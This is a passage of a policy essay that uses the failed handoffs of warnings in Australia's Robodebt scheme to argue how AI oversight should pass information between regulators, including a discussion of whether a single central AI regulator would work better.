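Given the detection arithmetic, we would expect somebody to catch Robodebt's legal fault, and several people did. The failures came afterwards, when the information had to pass from one body to the next. A chain of handoffs can fail even if each handoff is fairly reliable. If information has to pass through four handoffs and each works 80 percent of the time, it reaches the end only about 41 percent of the time. If each worked 95 percent of the time, it would reach the end about 81 percent of the time.

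A handoff of information is more likely to work if a named recipient has a duty to respond by a deadline and both sides can see the same evidence. Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would repair handoffs in these ways.

| Condition | What went wrong | What the royal commission recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | Senior officials did not get important tribunal rulings | Bring significant rulings to the attention of the department's head |
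| Deadline | Outside legal advice stayed in draft | Finalise draft advice within three months, or record why not |
| Duty to respond | Departments gave the Ombudsman incomplete answers | Require officials by law to use their best endeavours to assist him |
| Shared evidence | The Cabinet committee did not get the legal advice | Attach such advice to budget proposals |

The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle. By February 2026 it had implemented those on budget proposals and the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The reforms let the Ombudsman's staff search a department's computer systems for relevant records, so they no longer have to rely on officials to find and send everything.

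The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee heard disagreement about whether the changes to the Ombudsman's powers would be enough. Civil Liberties Australia called them "piecemeal" and pointed out that the Ombudsman still could not decide a complaint. Law professor Matthew Groves saw the changes as one sensible part of wider reforms that included replacing the tribunal. Both points seem fair. Better access would have helped Glenn in 2017, but he did not use the power he already had to compel evidence.

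Naming someone to receive warnings does little good if that person is responsible for the problem. Carney's rulings went back to the department that was running the scheme, which had a strong incentive to treat them as isolated cases. An important warning should therefore go to at least one person outside the organisation it concerns. A duty to respond also needs a limit, because an official who has to answer thousands of trivial warnings will start sending the same letter to everyone. The rules could let her reject a warning quickly if she gives a reason that others can check.

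Existing arrangements for AI meet these conditions only in part. Transluce has a named recipient for concerns about OpenAI, the board's safety committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and the agreement does not require any regulator to respond. The EU has a more promising route, because its panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" then use its powers, but it is not required to act.

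Redactions make it harder for overseers to share evidence. An evaluator may know that a model is dangerous but be unable to show a regulator why. A company could avoid this by agreeing in advance to let evaluators give the full evidence to a named regulator in confidence, even if the public sees only a summary. This would depend on the company's agreement unless a law required it.

### The alternative of one central regulator

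A single AI regulator would need fewer handoffs. People would know where to complain, and the regulator could not say the problem was somebody else's job. It could also pool scarce experts, since each of the EU's 27 member states would struggle to staff even a small evaluation unit. It might notice that a hospital and a bank were having trouble with the same model, whereas separate health and banking regulators would each see only one of the two cases.

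Percy and d'Avila Garcez partly support this approach, but they don't want to rely on any single mechanism. When the greatest risks come from the underlying models, they suggest borrowing more from the oversight of finance and communications networks. Licences for suppliers, certificates for models and independent safety bodies would then matter more than audits of the companies that build on those models.

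A well-equipped regulator could do better than three weak overseers. Suppose it has a 0.85 chance of catching a fault when its evidence is sound, and its legal powers reduce its chance of being misled to 0.05. It would have about a 0.19 chance of missing the fault, compared with 0.345 for the three overseers who share the company's files. The advantage comes from its powers and resources, and a central regulator without them would do worse than the three.

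The main danger of having a single regulator is that nobody else may be able to correct its mistakes. The regulator would also be an obvious target for lobbying and political pressure, which critics already fear at CAISI, the US government's testing centre. And it would have to understand fields as different as acne treatment, driverless taxis and consumer loans.

Merging regulators may neither ensure good supervision nor remove the need for handoffs, as Britain found with financial regulation. It combined several regulators into the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, insurers and investment firms. In September 2007 customers of the bank Northern Rock queued in the streets to withdraw their money. The authority's own review found that it had supervised the bank inadequately. A parliamentary committee also criticised unclear leadership among the authority, the Treasury and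 the Bank of England, which shared responsibility for financial stability. In 2013 Britain split the authority's work between two new regulators.

A central AI regulator might not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme relied on simple division and would have fallen outside a legal remit limited to machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, whatever the technology. That body would still have had to deal with officials who were willing to mislead the Ombudsman.

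A mixed arrangement seems better than either extreme. A central body could collect incident reports, test general-purpose models and run laboratories that other regulators share, like the crime laboratories in Ostrom's studies. Regulators for health, transport and benefits would still decide how people may use AI in their fields. The EU AI Act already divides the work roughly this way, with the AI Office supervising general-purpose models and national authorities supervising most uses.

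This arrangement needs a reliable way to pass cases between bodies, and the other regulators need to keep the power to act when the central body does not. Under such a system in 2017, Carney's first ruling might have gone to the central body, which would have had 30 days to say whether other people's debts had the same fault. If it had not replied, the tribunal would have published the ruling, and the Ombudsman could have taken the question to court.
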